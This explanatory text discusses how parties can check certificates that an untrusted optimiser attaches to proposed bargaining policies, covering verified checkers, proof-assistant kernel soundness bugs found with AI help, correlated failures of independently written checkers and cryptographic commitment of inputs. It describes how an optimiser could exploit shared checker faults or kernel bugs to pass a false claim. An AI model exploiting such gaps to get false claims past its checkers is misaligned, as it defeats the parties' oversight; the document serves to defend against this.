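Chatterjee and colleagues proved in Isabelle that all their certificates for reachability and expected rewards are sound, and that the checking algorithm tests the right conditions. They also proved the standard results they took from the literature. Isabelle then exported the algorithm as a Standard ML program that calculates with exact fractions. The proofs do not cover the software that builds the process from a model description, writes it to a file and reads it back. A parser that dropped a row would cause the same false acceptance here as in the cluster. The export step and the Standard ML compiler must also be trusted.

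The earlier count of 396 certified benchmarks out of 447 comes from the check built into the model checker Storm, which nobody has formally verified. Chatterjee and colleagues timed the verified checker separately. With it, a run took roughly twice as long as Storm alone needed to compute an exact answer and its certificate, and more instances exceeded the limits of 15 minutes and 16 gigabytes of memory. The checker itself usually finished within 30 seconds on processes with up to about a million states. Parsing, which the proof does not cover, was a major bottleneck. Although unverified, Storm's built-in check uncovered bugs in the code that Chatterjee and colleagues had added to Storm.

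None of this is yet a bargaining checker, because it handles one reward table at a time and has no weights. Bargaining claims are not hard to translate, however. The parties can add their weighted rewards into one table, then apply the same kind of shift and random stopping that fits discounted utilities to the certificates of Baier and colleagues. These certificates attach rewards to states, so each state-action pair becomes a separate state, and the earlier example with 1,000 states and 10 actions grows to about 11,000 states, well within the checker's range. The proof would not cover the translation or the argument about the two means behind the Nash test. Chatterjee and colleagues list the lack of a formally verified checker as a limitation of Baier and colleagues' 2024 certificates.

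### Checkers for LEDA

Eyad Alkassar and colleagues verified several checkers from LEDA, the library whose planarity bug led Mehlhorn and Näher to require certificates. The checkers are written in C, and the team verified them with Isabelle and VCC, an automatic verifier for C programs. Lars Noschinski and colleagues later did the verification entirely in Isabelle, using AutoCorres, a tool that translates C code into Isabelle and proves the translation correct. One of the checkers they verified confirms that a network is not planar. Verifying it required proving a harder theorem than the host of the seating problem needs, but the program is still short.

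In both projects the proof ends at the C code, so a user still has to trust that the compiled program behaves as the C code does. With the VCC method, the user must also trust VCC.

### The vote-count checker, proved down to machine code

*Verified Certificate Checking for Counting Votes* (Ghale, Pattinson and colleagues, 2018) closed the gap between source code and machine code. It deals with the single transferable vote, which Ireland, Malta and Australia use to fill several seats at once. Voters rank the candidates, and a candidate whose votes reach a quota wins a seat. Any surplus votes pass to the next choices on the ballots at reduced weight. If seats remain and nobody else reaches the quota, the candidate with the fewest votes is eliminated, and those ballots also pass to their next choices. Scrutineers from the parties and the public can watch every step of a hand count, but counting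 software usually produces only a result. Researchers who examined the program used in New South Wales found errors that had, with high probability, given at least one seat to the wrong candidate.

A vote-counting program writes a certificate that records the state of the count after each step. A separate checker then confirms that the rules allow every step, or reports which step is wrong. The slogan "verify the verifier" refers to proving this checker correct, which takes much less work than proving a counting program correct. A certificate also handles ties better than a recount by a second program. If two candidates tie for elimination, either may drop out, so two correct programs can reach different results, but the certificate records which candidate the program eliminated.

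Ghale and colleagues first wrote each counting rule as a logical description in the proof assistant HOL4. The elimination rule, for example, requires that seats remain, no votes are waiting, and the eliminated candidate has no more votes than any other. For each rule, they then wrote a function that takes two successive states and returns true or false, and proved in HOL4 that it returns true exactly when the description holds. A HOL4 tool translated the functions into a program in CakeML, a language whose compiler has been proved correct, and produced a proof that the program matches them. They ran the compiler inside HOL4, which took about half an hour instead of a second or two, so that the final theorem would refer to the machine code alone.

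According to that theorem, the program prints "Certificate OK" exactly when the lines it reads form a valid certificate. The theorem assumes that the code is correctly loaded in the memory of an x86-64 processor, the usual kind in personal computers, and that the file system is in order. The program may also run out of memory and stop. The processor in the theorem is a mathematical model, so a faulty chip can still produce a wrong answer.

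| Election in the Australian Capital Territory | Ballots | Seats | Candidates | Certificate (MB) | Checking time (s) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Brindabella 2008 | 63,334 | 5 | 19 | 54.4 | 86 |
| Ginninderra 2008 | 60,049 | 5 | 27 | 83.0 | 118 |
| Molonglo 2008 | 88,266 | 7 | 40 | 211.2 | 329 |
| Brindabella 2012 | 63,562 | 5 | 20 | 74.5 | 75 |
| Ginninderra 2012 | 66,076 | 5 | 28 | 90.1 | 191 |
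| Molonglo 2012 | 91,534 | 7 | 27 | 158.7 | 286 |

These times are for one core of a laptop processor. On randomly generated elections with 20 candidates, checking took 461 seconds for 100,000 ballots and 4,224 seconds for 400,000. The time grew faster than the number of ballots, but slow checking hardly matters for a result that has to stand for years.

Ghale and colleagues also tested a counting program they had written without any proof. It named the right winners in all six elections, but the checker rejected its certificates for the 2008 Brindabella and Ginninderra elections at the sixth line. The cause was a subtle error in the elimination rule, which comparing winners would not have revealed.

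If the same method were used for bargaining, the proof would also cover the parser, the arithmetic and the compiler. The mathematics would be harder, because a bargaining checker has to establish a fact about every possible policy, while the vote checker replays a procedure whose rules define a correct count.

| Component | Handwritten checker | Isabelle checker | HOL4 and CakeML checker |
|---|---|---|---|
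| Soundness argument | Must be right | Proof covers it | Proof covers it |
| Checking code | Must be right | Proof covers it | Proof covers it |
| Parser | Must be right | Must be right | Proof covers the code, but someone must read the definition of the format |
| Arithmetic and compiler | Must be right | Must be right | Proof covers them |
| Operating system and processor | Must be right | Must be right | Must behave like the model in the theorem |
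| Kernel of the proof assistant | Not needed | Must be right | Must be right |
| Formal statement | Not needed | Someone must read it | Someone must read it |

### How to believe a formal statement

The vote-count theorem depends on a definition of a valid certificate that includes the functions for reading numbers and names from the file. If one of these functions misread a fraction, the theorem would still be true, because the machine code would misread it in the same way. The proof means that B doesn't have to trust the parser's code, but B must still read these functions as part of the theorem's statement.

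The statement also leaves the quota open. Versions of the voting system differ on it, so Ghale and colleagues made it a number at the top of the certificate. In their worked example, five ballots fill two seats from three candidates, here called Ann, Bob and Cat. Ann has three first preferences and the others have one each. With the correct quota of 8/3, Ann has a surplus of 1/3. Two thirds of it goes to Cat and the rest to Bob, so Cat beats Bob by 11/9 to 10/9. If the certificate gave the quota as 3, Ann would have no surplus, Bob and Cat would tie, and the rules would allow a count that eliminates Cat and elects Bob. A scrutineer therefore has to check the quota against the electoral law, just as B has to check the disagreement point against the one it submitted.

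Robert Pollack described the general problem in *How to Believe a Machine-Checked Proof* (1998), using the example of a claimed machine-checked proof of Fermat's Last Theorem. A reader needs to know that the proof follows the rules of the formal system, which a simple independent program can confirm, and that the formal statement expresses Fermat's Last Theorem. No program can confirm the second point, because the theorem the reader has in mind is not a formal object.

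Another difficulty is that proof assistants let users define their own notation, so what appears on the screen may not be what the kernel checked. In *Pollack-Inconsistency* (2012), Freek Wiedijk called a system Pollack-consistent if it can correctly read back the formulas it prints, and showed with examples that many proof assistants were not. Someone who wanted to mislead B could define a symbol that looks like the ordinary "≤" but means something else, or a set called "available policies" that contains only the proposal.

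Honest slips are more likely. For the bargaining checker, the formal statement would be roughly that if the checker accepts policy π, then for every policy σ that leaves no party below its disagreement utility,

$$\prod_i \big(u_i(\sigma) - d_i\big) \le \prod_i \big(u_i(\pi) - d_i\big).$$

Those symbols rely on formal definitions of a policy, expected utility and the discount. Suppose the definitions mistakenly discount the first day's reward too, so that every policy's utility is 0.9 times its correct value, while the disagreement utilities stay as the parties submitted them, at 5 for A and 2 for B. The correct Nash solution is a mixture of 25 per cent x and 75 per cent y. The faulty definition raises the share of x to about 36 per cent, which lowers B's utility by about 0.44. Someone could still write a checker for the faulty definition and give a complete proof that the checker is sound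 with respect to it.

A party can guard against such slips by having the author prove simple facts with known answers. If the formal utility of y in the running example came out as 5.4 instead of 6, the mistake would be obvious. The party can also ask for a proof that some input satisfies all the theorem's assumptions, because a theorem with contradictory assumptions is true of every checker, even a faulty one.

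### Metamath and the smallest proof checkers

A general proof checker can be very short. Metamath is a formal language for mathematics, and Raph Levien wrote a checker for it in about 350 lines of Python. Given a library of axioms and theorems written in Metamath, it can check proofs in most of ordinary mathematics.

A Metamath checker can be so short because Metamath has essentially one rule, substitution. A proof is a list of names of earlier statements, which the checker processes in order while keeping a stack of formulas. When it reaches the name of a theorem, it takes the formulas that the theorem requires off the stack and works out what each variable must stand for. It then confirms that the formulas match and puts the theorem's conclusion on the stack. The proof succeeds if the claimed formula is the only one left at the end. The checker only compares strings of symbols, so it needs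 no arithmetic library and no definition of what the symbols mean.

The checker doesn't interpret the statements it checks, so the reader has to. Metamath treats definitions as axioms, and Levien's checker accepts even contradictory ones, so the library's maintainers check definitions with another program. A claim that a policy is the Nash solution also depends on layers of definitions, from sets through real numbers and infinite sums to expected values, and an error in any of them can change the claim. The checker's 350 lines run on a Python interpreter, which is a very large program. A tiny program can therefore check the logic, but the trusted base of a particular claim is much bigger.

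Proof size is also a drawback of such a checker when the proof contains a lot of arithmetic. The example with 1,000 states needs about 10 million multiplications. If each one took a hundred proof steps, the proof would have a billion steps. The arithmetic checker does the same work in about a second.

### Faults in proof-assistant kernels

The Rocq and Lean kernels are much larger than Metamath's checker. Since September 2025, their developers have fixed a series of faults that allowed someone to prove False, a statement that is never true. Anything follows from False, so such a fault lets someone "prove" any soundness theorem.

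Rocq Prover's changelog lists three such inconsistencies that the developers fixed in version 9.1 in September 2025. All were in the *guard checker*, which ensures that recursive definitions terminate. Another guard checker fault lasted until version 9.2 in March 2026. According to Red Hat Bugzilla, a function could escape the check by passing itself to a second function. Users are usually advised to run Rocq's command for listing the assumptions behind a theorem, but Bugzilla reports that the command listed none for the resulting proof of False.

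OSV's *CVE-2026-72714* (2026), an entry in a public vulnerability database, describes another fault, which affected Rocq versions up to 9.2.0. The universe check prevents paradoxes about types that contain themselves. If a user switched the check off inside one module, the kernel left it off after the module ended, although Rocq displayed it as on. The developers' public list of critical bugs, Rocq Prover's *critical-bugs.md*, includes a fault shared by the kernel and the project's separate checker.

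Several faults were found in Lean in quick succession in the summer of 2026. According to Lean's release notes of 22 July 2026, Patrick Hulin found a kernel bug with the help of the AI model GPT-5.6 Sol. Exploiting it required running a malicious program alongside the kernel, so the bug did not affect people who used *comparator*, the tool Lean's developers recommend for checking proofs that may be dishonest.

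Three days later Ramana Kumar, one of the four people behind the vote-count checker, published an AI-assisted "disproof" of the Collatz conjecture, a famous open problem about whole numbers. According to the developers' account, quoted by skybrian in *Postmortem for Lean kernel soundness bug #14576*, Kiran Gopinathan reduced the disproof to a short proof of False on 28 July and reported it, and the developers had a fix within an hour. The fault was in how the kernel checked certain data types nested inside others.

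This time comparator gave no protection. An independent checker called nanoda did not have the bug, but according to Lean's release notes of 28 July 2026, Kumar had combined that bug with a different one in nanoda, so both programs accepted the false proof. Lawrence Paulson, the creator of Isabelle, discussed the case in Machine Logic's *Why is it all in the kernel?* He did not gloat, since users have found soundness bugs in Isabelle too.

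Lean's release notes of 10 August 2026 list a dozen kernel fixes and improvements, two of them for soundness bugs that could mislead users of comparator. The 14 September notes describe three more ways to prove False, all reported by Daniel Selsam of OpenAI after using the company's internal models. One arose because the result of a kernel comparison could depend on earlier comparisons, and nanoda caught the exploits. Nanoda accepted a false proof that used another. The third came from Lean's runtime, the software underneath the kernel, where a 32-bit counter could overflow on machines with at least 18 gigabytes of free memory.

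The same release requires a newer version of GMP, the arithmetic library that Storm also uses for its fractions, because bugs in older versions could make Lean's results unsound. The arithmetic library is therefore part of the trusted base even in a mature system like Lean.

A checker can accept a false proof even if its kernel has no fault. Trail of Bits' *A “proof” of Fermat’s Last Theorem that fits the margin* (2026) describes a few lines that Lean accepted as a proof of the theorem Pollack had used as his example. The researchers exploited a fault in a function that extracts parts of a text, whose compiled version did not match its mathematical model. They had found the fault while using GPT-5.6 to review code.

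Lean's developers have responded with fixes, more checks inside the kernel and a promise to pay for more independent checkers. Lean Kernel Arena runs alternative kernels on a common set of proofs, some of which a sound kernel must reject. Another approach is to verify the kernel itself. *Lean4Lean* (2024) presents a Lean checker written in Lean, with proofs that parts of it are correct. The work exposed a soundness bug, which the developers fixed.

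How much these faults matter depends on who writes the proof. The developers note that the three routes closed in September need deliberately constructed input and will not arise in ordinary work. If people whom the parties trust prove a checker sound, a kernel bug does harm only if the proof contains, by chance, the construction that triggers it and the theorem is false. An optimiser that sends a new proof with every policy poses a greater risk, because it is untrusted, it chooses every symbol the kernel reads, and AI models have already helped to find several of these bugs.

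### Choosing between an arithmetic checker and a general one

| | Arithmetic checker | General proof checker |
|---|---|---|
| Size | Fewer than 20 lines of pseudocode, plus parser and arithmetic library | About 350 lines of Python for Metamath, far more for Lean or Rocq |
| Certificate | Tables of numbers | A formal proof for each policy |
| Claims it can check | Pareto and Nash claims for a finite Markov decision process | Anything the parties can define and the optimiser can prove |
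| New bargaining rule | Needs a new test and a new soundness argument | Needs a new formal statement |
| What a party must read | The code and the argument, or one formal theorem | The definitions and the statement of each claim |
| What the optimiser controls | Numbers in a fixed format | The whole proof |

The arithmetic checker is the safer choice for a cluster or any other process whose states the parties can list. The optimiser can send it only numbers, so an attacker would have to find a fault in the parser or the arithmetic. The parties can still use a proof assistant to prove the checker sound, once, before the optimiser proposes anything. A bug in the proof assistant's kernel could then help the optimiser only if the optimiser had written that proof.

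The general checker becomes necessary when a model has too many states for its value function to be stored in a table. For a model with 10³⁰ states, a proof may still cover every state with one formula. General proofs can also handle exact claims with numbers that fractions cannot express, such as the three-party example whose solution involves 1/√3. But the parties must read a new formal statement whenever the claim changes, and they depend on a kernel that must work correctly on any input the optimiser sends.

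## Checkers written separately by each party

If every party relies on one proven checker, a mistake in its formal statement, or in the kernel that checked its proof, misleads all of them. Each party can instead ask someone it trusts to write a checker, and the parties can agree to adopt a policy only if every checker accepts the certificate. Turning the pseudocode into a program is a small job, whereas proving a checker correct in Isabelle or HOL4 needs specialists.

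### Many small checkers for one vote count

*Vote Counting as Mathematical Proof* (Pattinson, 2015) proposed this for elections, three years before Pattinson helped build the CakeML checker. Any scrutineer can follow a hand count, but only a few experts can judge whether a counting program has been formally verified correctly. Pattinson therefore wanted a certificate that lists every rule applied in the count, as a logical proof lists its steps, so that anyone who can program can check it.

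First-past-the-post elections need three rules. The first starts the count with every ballot uncounted and every tally at zero. The second removes an uncounted ballot and adds one to the tally of the candidate it names. The third declares a candidate the winner when no ballots remain and no other candidate has more votes. With two ballots for Bob and one each for Alice, Claire and Darren, the certificate has seven lines: the start, five counted ballots and the declaration that Bob has won. The checker takes about ten lines of Haskell, roughly the length of the rules themselves. A simple form of the single transferable vote has eight rules, each of which needs at most six lines of Haskell. The rules do not interact, so extra ones make the checker longer but no harder to write. In *Modular Synthesis of Provably Correct Vote Counting Programs*, Verity and Pattinson later extended the approach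 to the scheme the Australian National University's union uses to elect its board.

Pattinson argues that because checkers are so simple, trust in a result should rise substantially once checkers written by different people, ideally many, have accepted its certificate. He did not test this by commissioning a set of checkers and measuring how often they erred together.

His proposal carries over to bargaining with one complication. A programmer who knows the electoral law can see why a vote checker tests each line, but needs the soundness argument to see why a bargaining checker tests the inequalities in a certificate. If that argument has a gap, ten programmers can all copy the inequalities correctly and still write checkers with the same flaw.

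### Do separately written programs fail separately?

Suppose each of three checkers has a one in a hundred chance of wrongly accepting a false claim. If their errors are independent, the chance that all three accept it is one in a million. But if there is also a one in a thousand chance that something common to all three misleads them, the risk stays above one in a thousand however many checkers the parties add.

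Engineers had similar hopes for *N-version programming*, a method from the 1970s in which several teams write the same program, the versions run side by side, and the majority's output is used. In 1986 Knight and Leveson published a test of the assumption that the versions fail independently, in *An Experimental Evaluation of the Assumption of Independence in Multi-Version Programming*. They gave the same specification to students at the University of Virginia and the University of California, Irvine. The program had to decide from simulated radar echoes whether to launch an interceptor against a missile, using fifteen conditions such as whether a set of points fits inside a circle of a given radius. The students could consult any reference book but were told not to discuss the project with each other. Each program had to pass its own set of 200 random tests, because a shared set could have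 removed the same faults from all of them. Knight and Leveson then ran the 27 programs on a million random inputs and compared the results with those of a thoroughly tested reference program.

Six of the programs never failed, and the worst was right on 99 per cent of the inputs. But two or more programs failed together on 1,255 inputs, and on two of those inputs eight programs failed. If the programs had failed independently at the same individual rates, two or more would have failed together on about 127 inputs.

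About half of the faults in the preliminary analysis involved more than one program, and every shared fault that Knight and Leveson had found by then appeared in programs from both universities. Four programmers compared the cosines of two angles instead of the angles themselves, which is equivalent in exact arithmetic but not when a computer rounds. Others checked whether three points lie on a line and forgot that the angle between them can be 180 degrees as well as zero. One program with this fault failed on 231 inputs, including all 37 on which another program with the fault failed. Experience did little to prevent such mistakes, since the programmer with the most experience of real-time systems made several of the same ones as others.

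Algirdas Avizienis, who had helped devise N-version programming, and three of his former students rejected the result. They described the programs as a small class project with too few tests and no disciplined development method. In their own experiment at the University of California, Los Angeles, six teams removed 82 faults before acceptance and found only one identical pair. In *A Reply to the Criticisms of the Knight & Leveson Experiment*, Knight and Leveson answered that programs with quite different faults can still fail on the same input, and that the Los Angeles group had never tested whether its versions failed independently. The group's 64-page specification had also fixed algorithms and data structures, which left the versions little room to differ. A NASA-led team that included one of the critics later ran 20 programs on 921,000 inputs and also rejected the hypothesis that they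 failed independently. In 2005 Cai, Lyu (one of the critics) and Vouk still called the matter debatable in *An Experimental Evaluation on Reliability Features of N-Version Programming*.

Knight and Leveson claimed only that such systems may be less reliable than calculations based on independence predict. The parties' rule is also stricter than a majority vote, because one correct checker is enough to block a false claim. But the parties are worse off in that an untrusted optimiser chooses its own certificate, whereas the 1986 inputs were random. If the optimiser knows of a fault that all the checkers share, it can trigger that fault every time, even if a random input would do so only 37 times in a million.

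### Checkers written by AI models

Parties may now ask AI models to write their checkers. In *N-Version Programming with Coding Agents*, Ron, Baudry and Monperrus (2026) tested whether such programs are more diverse by giving the 1986 specification to five coding-agent systems, which ran 23 models between them. They asked each model for one version in Pascal, one in Python and one in Rust, for a total of 69 attempts.

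| | Students (1986) | Coding agents (2026) |
|---|---|---|
| Programs that passed the 200 tests | 27 | 48 |
| Programs that never failed in a million runs | 6 | 27 |
| Failures of the worst program | 9,656 | 10,469 |
| Inputs on which two or more failed | 1,255 | 429 |
| Expected number if failures were independent | about 127 | about 115 |

More of the agents' programs were perfect, but the rest still failed together far too often. Most joint failures came from two conditions that require finding the smallest circle around three points. Many programs computed the circle that passes through all three points, which is larger than necessary when they form an obtuse triangle. Programs in all three languages and from several agent systems made this mistake. Some other failures came from the specification, which allowed two ways of measuring an angle that give different answers close to a threshold.

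Voting still helped when Ron and colleagues formed every possible group of three programs and let the majority decide. The mean number of failures fell from 387 for a single program to 131 for a group, and 68 per cent of the groups never failed, compared with 56 per cent of the single programs. The groups that failed averaged about 416 failures, and none had more than 419. Voting removed the mistakes that only one program made but left the common ones.

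Nogueira, Pattabiraman and colleagues (2026), in *A Systematic Methodology for Evaluating Failure Independence in LLM-Generated Code*, tested programs written by twelve models in five languages on 224 programming-contest problems. A majority vote among three programs gave 43 per cent of the improvement expected if the programs had failed independently, and a vote among five did no better. When one model wrote all three programs, the figure dropped to 27 per cent. Using different languages helped slightly, and using different prompts hardly helped at all. Even the strongest pair of models did no better together than the better of the two alone.

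They also read about 650 faulty programs by hand. One problem asked which values on a grid were connected, and 34 programs failed it in sixteen different patterns. Most failed because they reasoned from totals, such as the size of the grid, and ignored how the values were laid out. Programs can therefore look diverse in testing and still share a weakness.

Neither study tested certificate checkers, which are much simpler than most of the tasks studied, and Nogueira and colleagues left out the largest frontier models. But if A and B use the same model, they should expect little protection from having two programs. They would do better to use different models, or to have a person write one checker and a model write the other. In Nogueira and colleagues' tests, failures overlapped most on inputs at the limits of what a problem allows. For a bargaining checker, those would include states that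 lead only to themselves and parties whose gain is close to zero, so A and B should test such cases deliberately.

### What separate checkers still share

All the checkers implement the same description of the test, so an error in it could affect every one of them. The equations for the parties' utilities use only the actions that the proposed policy takes, and the description's author might mistakenly restrict the inequalities for V to those actions as well. Then no checker would test y when the optimiser proposes the coin toss between x and z. The coin toss would pass as the Nash solution, as it did when the parser lost the row for y, even though every program followed the description exactly. The parties can reduce this risk by agreeing on a set of false claims, such as this one, that every checker must reject before anyone relies on it.

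The checkers also share the input file, so if someone falsifies A's disagreement utility there, every checker accepts the wrong mixture. *Assessing the accuracy of the Australian Senate count* (Blom, Stark and colleagues, 2022) points out the same weakness in Australian Senate elections. The electoral commission publishes the preferences from the ballot papers in digital form, and anyone can recount them with one of several open-source programs. But if a software error or a security breach made the published file differ from the paper ballots, every recount would agree on the wrong numbers.

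A file format can also make correct programs give a wrong result. Many formats list only nonzero numbers to save space. If the line with B's reward for y goes missing from such a file, every checker that follows the format reads the reward as zero. Policy y then appears to be worth 6 to A and nothing to B, and the coin toss passes again. If the format requires every entry, including zeros, any checker can report the missing line as an error.

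Programs in different languages often rely on the same arithmetic. If two checkers both use the GMP library for fractions, a bug in GMP affects both. If they use floating point instead, the same sum usually rounds in the same direction in both, because most languages follow the same standard. The parties can ask one author to use a different fraction library or to write the few operations needed by hand.

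### When the checkers disagree

Suppose the optimiser claims the mixture worth (6.5, 5) as the Nash solution for the true disagreement point, and publishes V = 28/9. A's checker accepts, because its loop stops one action early and skips y. B's checker rejects and names the line that failed: the cluster's only state, with action y. Anyone can recompute that line. With the earlier weights of 2/9 and 1/3,

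$$\tfrac{2}{9}(0.6) + \tfrac{1}{3}(0.6) + 0.9 \times \tfrac{28}{9} = \tfrac{141}{45} > \tfrac{140}{45} = \tfrac{28}{9}.$$

The certificate is invalid, and neither side has to read the other's program to find out.

This works because each test in the checker is *local*, meaning that it uses a few entries from the file and the certificate and does not depend on the result of any other test. In the example with 1,000 states, recomputing one line takes about 1,000 multiplications instead of millions, which a spreadsheet can do. The parties can therefore agree in advance that a rejection counts only if it names a line. Otherwise, a party that disliked the policy could block it by claiming that its checker had failed. If the named line holds, the party that complained is at fault.

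Showing that a certificate is valid requires checking every line. One party that does so can protect the others from false claims, but it cannot prove a true claim to them unless they check it themselves or trust that someone honest did.

When the parties calculate the same line and get different results, they have different input data or read the description differently, so more computing will not help. For example, if A's parser had dropped the row for y, A would look for that line in its data and immediately see that it was missing.

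Cryptographers have studied how a weak computer can decide between stronger ones that disagree. *Practical delegation of computation using multiple servers* (Canetti, Riva and Rothblum, 2011) presents a method known as *refereed delegation*, in which a client hands a computation to several servers and is guaranteed the correct answer as long as one of them is honest. If two servers report different results, the client asks each for a short fingerprint of its machine's state halfway through. If the fingerprints match, the servers diverged later; if not, they diverged earlier. The client keeps halving the remaining stretch in this way. After about twenty rounds, a computation of a million steps is reduced to a single step, which the client carries out itself to see which server is wrong. *Refereed delegation of computation* (2013) presents a prototype, Quin, that ran Windows programs this way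 on commercial cloud servers.

The client has to search because each step of an ordinary computation depends on the one before. A bargaining certificate needs no search, since the table V is already written out and B can point directly to the line that fails. Refereed delegation is still useful to a party that cannot run a checker. That party could let A and B run theirs, accept if they agree, and recompute the disputed line if they don't. A and B could then collude against it, which is a realistic worry when the policy divides something among the three of them.

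### The New South Wales count

Outsiders found the counting error in the 2012 New South Wales council elections by recomputing the results. The electoral commission published a functional specification but not its counting software. Conway, Blom and colleagues wrote their own counting program from the specification, and they report in *An analysis of New South Wales electronic vote counting* (2016) that writing one takes a couple of days, not including testing.

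The fault concerned surplus votes, which New South Wales redistributes by drawing a random sample of the elected candidate's ballots. The sample should come only from the ballots that took the candidate over the quota. In the town of Griffith, Paul Rossetto had received 83 votes from the surpluses of elected candidates and then 99 more when another candidate dropped out. The 99 put him over the quota, but the official software drew from all 182. This favoured Alison Balind over Rina Mercuri, who narrowly missed a seat. Because the draw is random, recounts can give different results, so Conway and colleagues simulated a million counts. They estimated that a correct count would have given Mercuri a 91 per cent chance of winning, and that the software had cut it to about 10 per cent.

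The specification's prose described the right rule, but its pseudocode included the earlier transfers, and so did the official program. An expert had certified that the specification matched the law, and a testing company had certified that the software matched the specification, but neither noticed the error. Conway and colleagues found it only after days of trying to reconcile their results with the commission's. If they had followed the pseudocode, the two programs would have agreed, and the error would probably have gone unnoticed. They also warned that they were not at all certain their own count was right.

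The commission corrected its program. The same team then found two new errors in the 2016 council elections. These errors distributed preferences wrongly in four places but probably did not change who won.

The reconciliation took so long partly because the commission published neither its code nor the source of its random choices. A certificate listing every rule application would have narrowed the dispute to whether 99 or 182 ballots were available at the thirteenth count. Comparing final results is a weaker test, since a program can name the right winners while breaking a rule, as Ghale and colleagues' unproven program did. Such comparisons are common nonetheless. For example, OpenTally's *Validation* lists 22 comparisons between that open-source counting program and official or independent counts.

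Using different tools, such as another compiler, can also expose faults. The Australian Capital Territory publishes its vote-counting code, and researchers found a setting in it that the program never initialised. Some compilers treated the setting as true and others as false, so the same code could produce different winners.

### One proven checker, several plain ones, or both

Several simple checkers are probably enough for a single agreement about a small model. The owners of the cluster could each have one within days. Different authors must write the checkers from an exact description of the test, and each checker must use exact fractions and identify a specific line whenever it rejects.

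A proven checker is worth the effort when the parties will check many policies, when some of them have nobody who can program, or when a wrong acceptance would do serious harm. It also guards against errors that all the unproven checkers can share. Ten programmers might each implement a test that skips the actions outside the proposed policy and notice nothing wrong, but nobody could complete a soundness proof for that test, because the coin toss is a counterexample.

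Plain checkers can catch faults in parts the proof doesn't cover, such as the parser, the compiler or the kernel of the proof assistant. Running both kinds is therefore better than adding a fourth or fifth plain checker, and it adds little work because they read the same certificate. Knight and Leveson observed that hardware designers look for ways in which all copies could fail together and change the designs to remove them, rather than waiting for diversity to arise by chance.

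B could go further and write a program that ignores V. It would compute the weights from the proposed utilities, find the best weighted score by solving the decision process, and compare that score with the limit. This takes longer than checking a certificate but is still practical with 1,000 states. An error in the description of the inequalities for V would not affect this program, but it would still depend on the argument about the two means and on the input file.

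## Tying the certificate to the utilities and fallbacks each party submitted

If someone changes one number in the input file before the optimiser starts, the optimiser can find the true Nash solution for the changed file and certify it correctly. Every checker described so far will accept that certificate, and the parties will adopt the wrong policy.

### Two false files with valid certificates

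In the running example, the true disagreement point is (2, 2) and the Nash solution is y, worth 6 to each party. Suppose someone lowers B's disagreement utility from 2 to −4, which makes B seem to need an agreement more than it does. Moving a fraction *t* of the way from y to x then gives gains of 4 + 2*t* for A and 10 − 4*t* for B. Their product is $40 + 4t - 8t^2$, which is largest at *t* = 1/4. The Nash solution for the altered file is a mix of 3/4 y and 1/4 x, worth 6.5 to A and 5 to B.

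Raising A's disagreement utility from 2 to 5, as in the earlier example, produces the same mixture. The gains become 1 + 2*t* and 4 − 4*t*, and their product, $4 + 4t - 8t^2$, also peaks at *t* = 1/4. In both files the mixture passes the Nash test, and a valid table V exists.

| | B's fallback lowered to −4 | A's fallback raised to 5 |
|---|---|---|
| Gains from the mixture (A, B) | 4.5, 9 | 1.5, 3 |
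| Score of x | 6/4.5 + 6/9 = 2 | 3/1.5 + 0/3 = 2 |
| Score of y | 4/4.5 + 10/9 = 2 | 1/1.5 + 4/3 = 2 |
| Score of z | 0/4.5 + 12/9 ≈ 1.33 | −3/1.5 + 6/3 = 0 |
| Limit on the scores | 2 | 2 |
| V | 2 | 6 |
| Limit on V at the start | 2 + 4/9 − 4/9 = 2 | 2 + 10/3 + 2/3 = 6 |

B loses two units for every unit A gains between y and x, so raising A's fallback by 3 has the same effect as lowering B's by 6. Smaller changes would have had no effect, because the solution stays at y until A's fallback passes 4 or B's drops below −2. A plausible result is therefore no evidence that the file is intact.

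B can discover the first change by checking its own entry, but the second leaves all of B's numbers intact. A could notice the second change but gains half a point from it, so A has little reason to complain. The same mixture also results if the file records A's and B's submissions correctly but adds two invented parties whose rewards and fallbacks copy A's. The product then counts A's gain three times, the limit rises to 4, and x and y both score exactly 4.

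A dishonest operator could use both false files at once. It sends A the file with B's fallback at −4, and B the file with A's fallback at 5, each with its own certificate. Both parties find their own entries unchanged, both checkers accept, and both certificates are for the same policy. So besides checking its own entries, each party needs to know that the other entries came from the parties named beside them, and that everyone is using one file, fixed before the optimiser started.

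### From submission to certificate

Two standard tools make this possible. A *hash function* turns a file of any length into a short value, which for the common SHA-256 function is 256 bits, usually written as 64 characters. Changing one digit of the file gives a completely different value, and nobody knows a practical way to find two files with the same value. A party can therefore commit to a document by publishing its hash. When the party later reveals the document, anyone can use the hash to confirm that it is the same one. *A Framework for Cryptographic Verifiability of End-to-End AI Pipelines* (2025) proposes that AI companies commit to their training data in this way without showing it. The other tool is a *digital signature*, a value that only the holder of a private key can compute for a given text and that anyone can check with the matching public key.

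A *recorder* must also collect the submissions. The optimiser's operator may take this role, because the steps below are meant to expose a dishonest recorder.

1. **Encoding.** The parties agree on exactly one way to write the file. They fix the list of parties and their public keys, the world model, the bargaining rule, the tolerance and the order of the entries, and they write every number as a fraction in lowest terms. They also give the negotiation an identifier.
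2. **Signed submission.** Each party writes down its reward table and disagreement utility, adds the identifier and a long random number, and signs the result.
3. **Commitment.** Each party sends the recorder only the hash of its signed submission.
4. **Receipt.** The recorder returns a signed receipt with the party's name, the hash, the identifier and the time. The party checks the signature straight away.
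5. **One published file.** When the recorder has published every commitment, the parties hand over their submissions, and the recorder combines them into one input file and publishes that too. Each party checks all the signatures and commitments, computes the hash of the whole file, compares it with the value the others obtained, and signs it.
6. **Certificate.** Only now does the optimiser start. Its certificate contains the file's hash, and the checker computes the hash of the file it has read and rejects the certificate if the two differ.

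The last step adds one line to the pseudocode and a hash function to the trusted base. Similar records already exist for AI agents that pass work to each other. The prototype in *Attesting Outputs and Delegation Ancestry in Multi-Agent AI Systems* (2026) puts a SHA-256 hash of the agent's output, a 128-bit random number and an expiry time in each record, writes the fields in a fixed order, and signs the record. The receiver recomputes the hash from the exact bytes it received. These checks show who issued an output and that nobody has changed it since, but not that its content is safe.

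### The attacks each step stops

If the recorder changes B's fallback to −4, anyone can see that B's signature no longer matches the entry, and the recorder cannot make a new signature without B's private key. This matters most when the changed number belongs to A, because B can detect a change that benefits A. Anyone can also detect invented parties, because the agreed list has no keys for them.

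The fixed encoding also prevents checkers from reading the same file differently. Suppose a file gave B's fallback twice, once as 2 and once as −4, and one checker kept the first value while another kept the last. Both parties would compute the same hash but check the certificate against different numbers. If the format forbids repeated entries, every checker rejects such a file.

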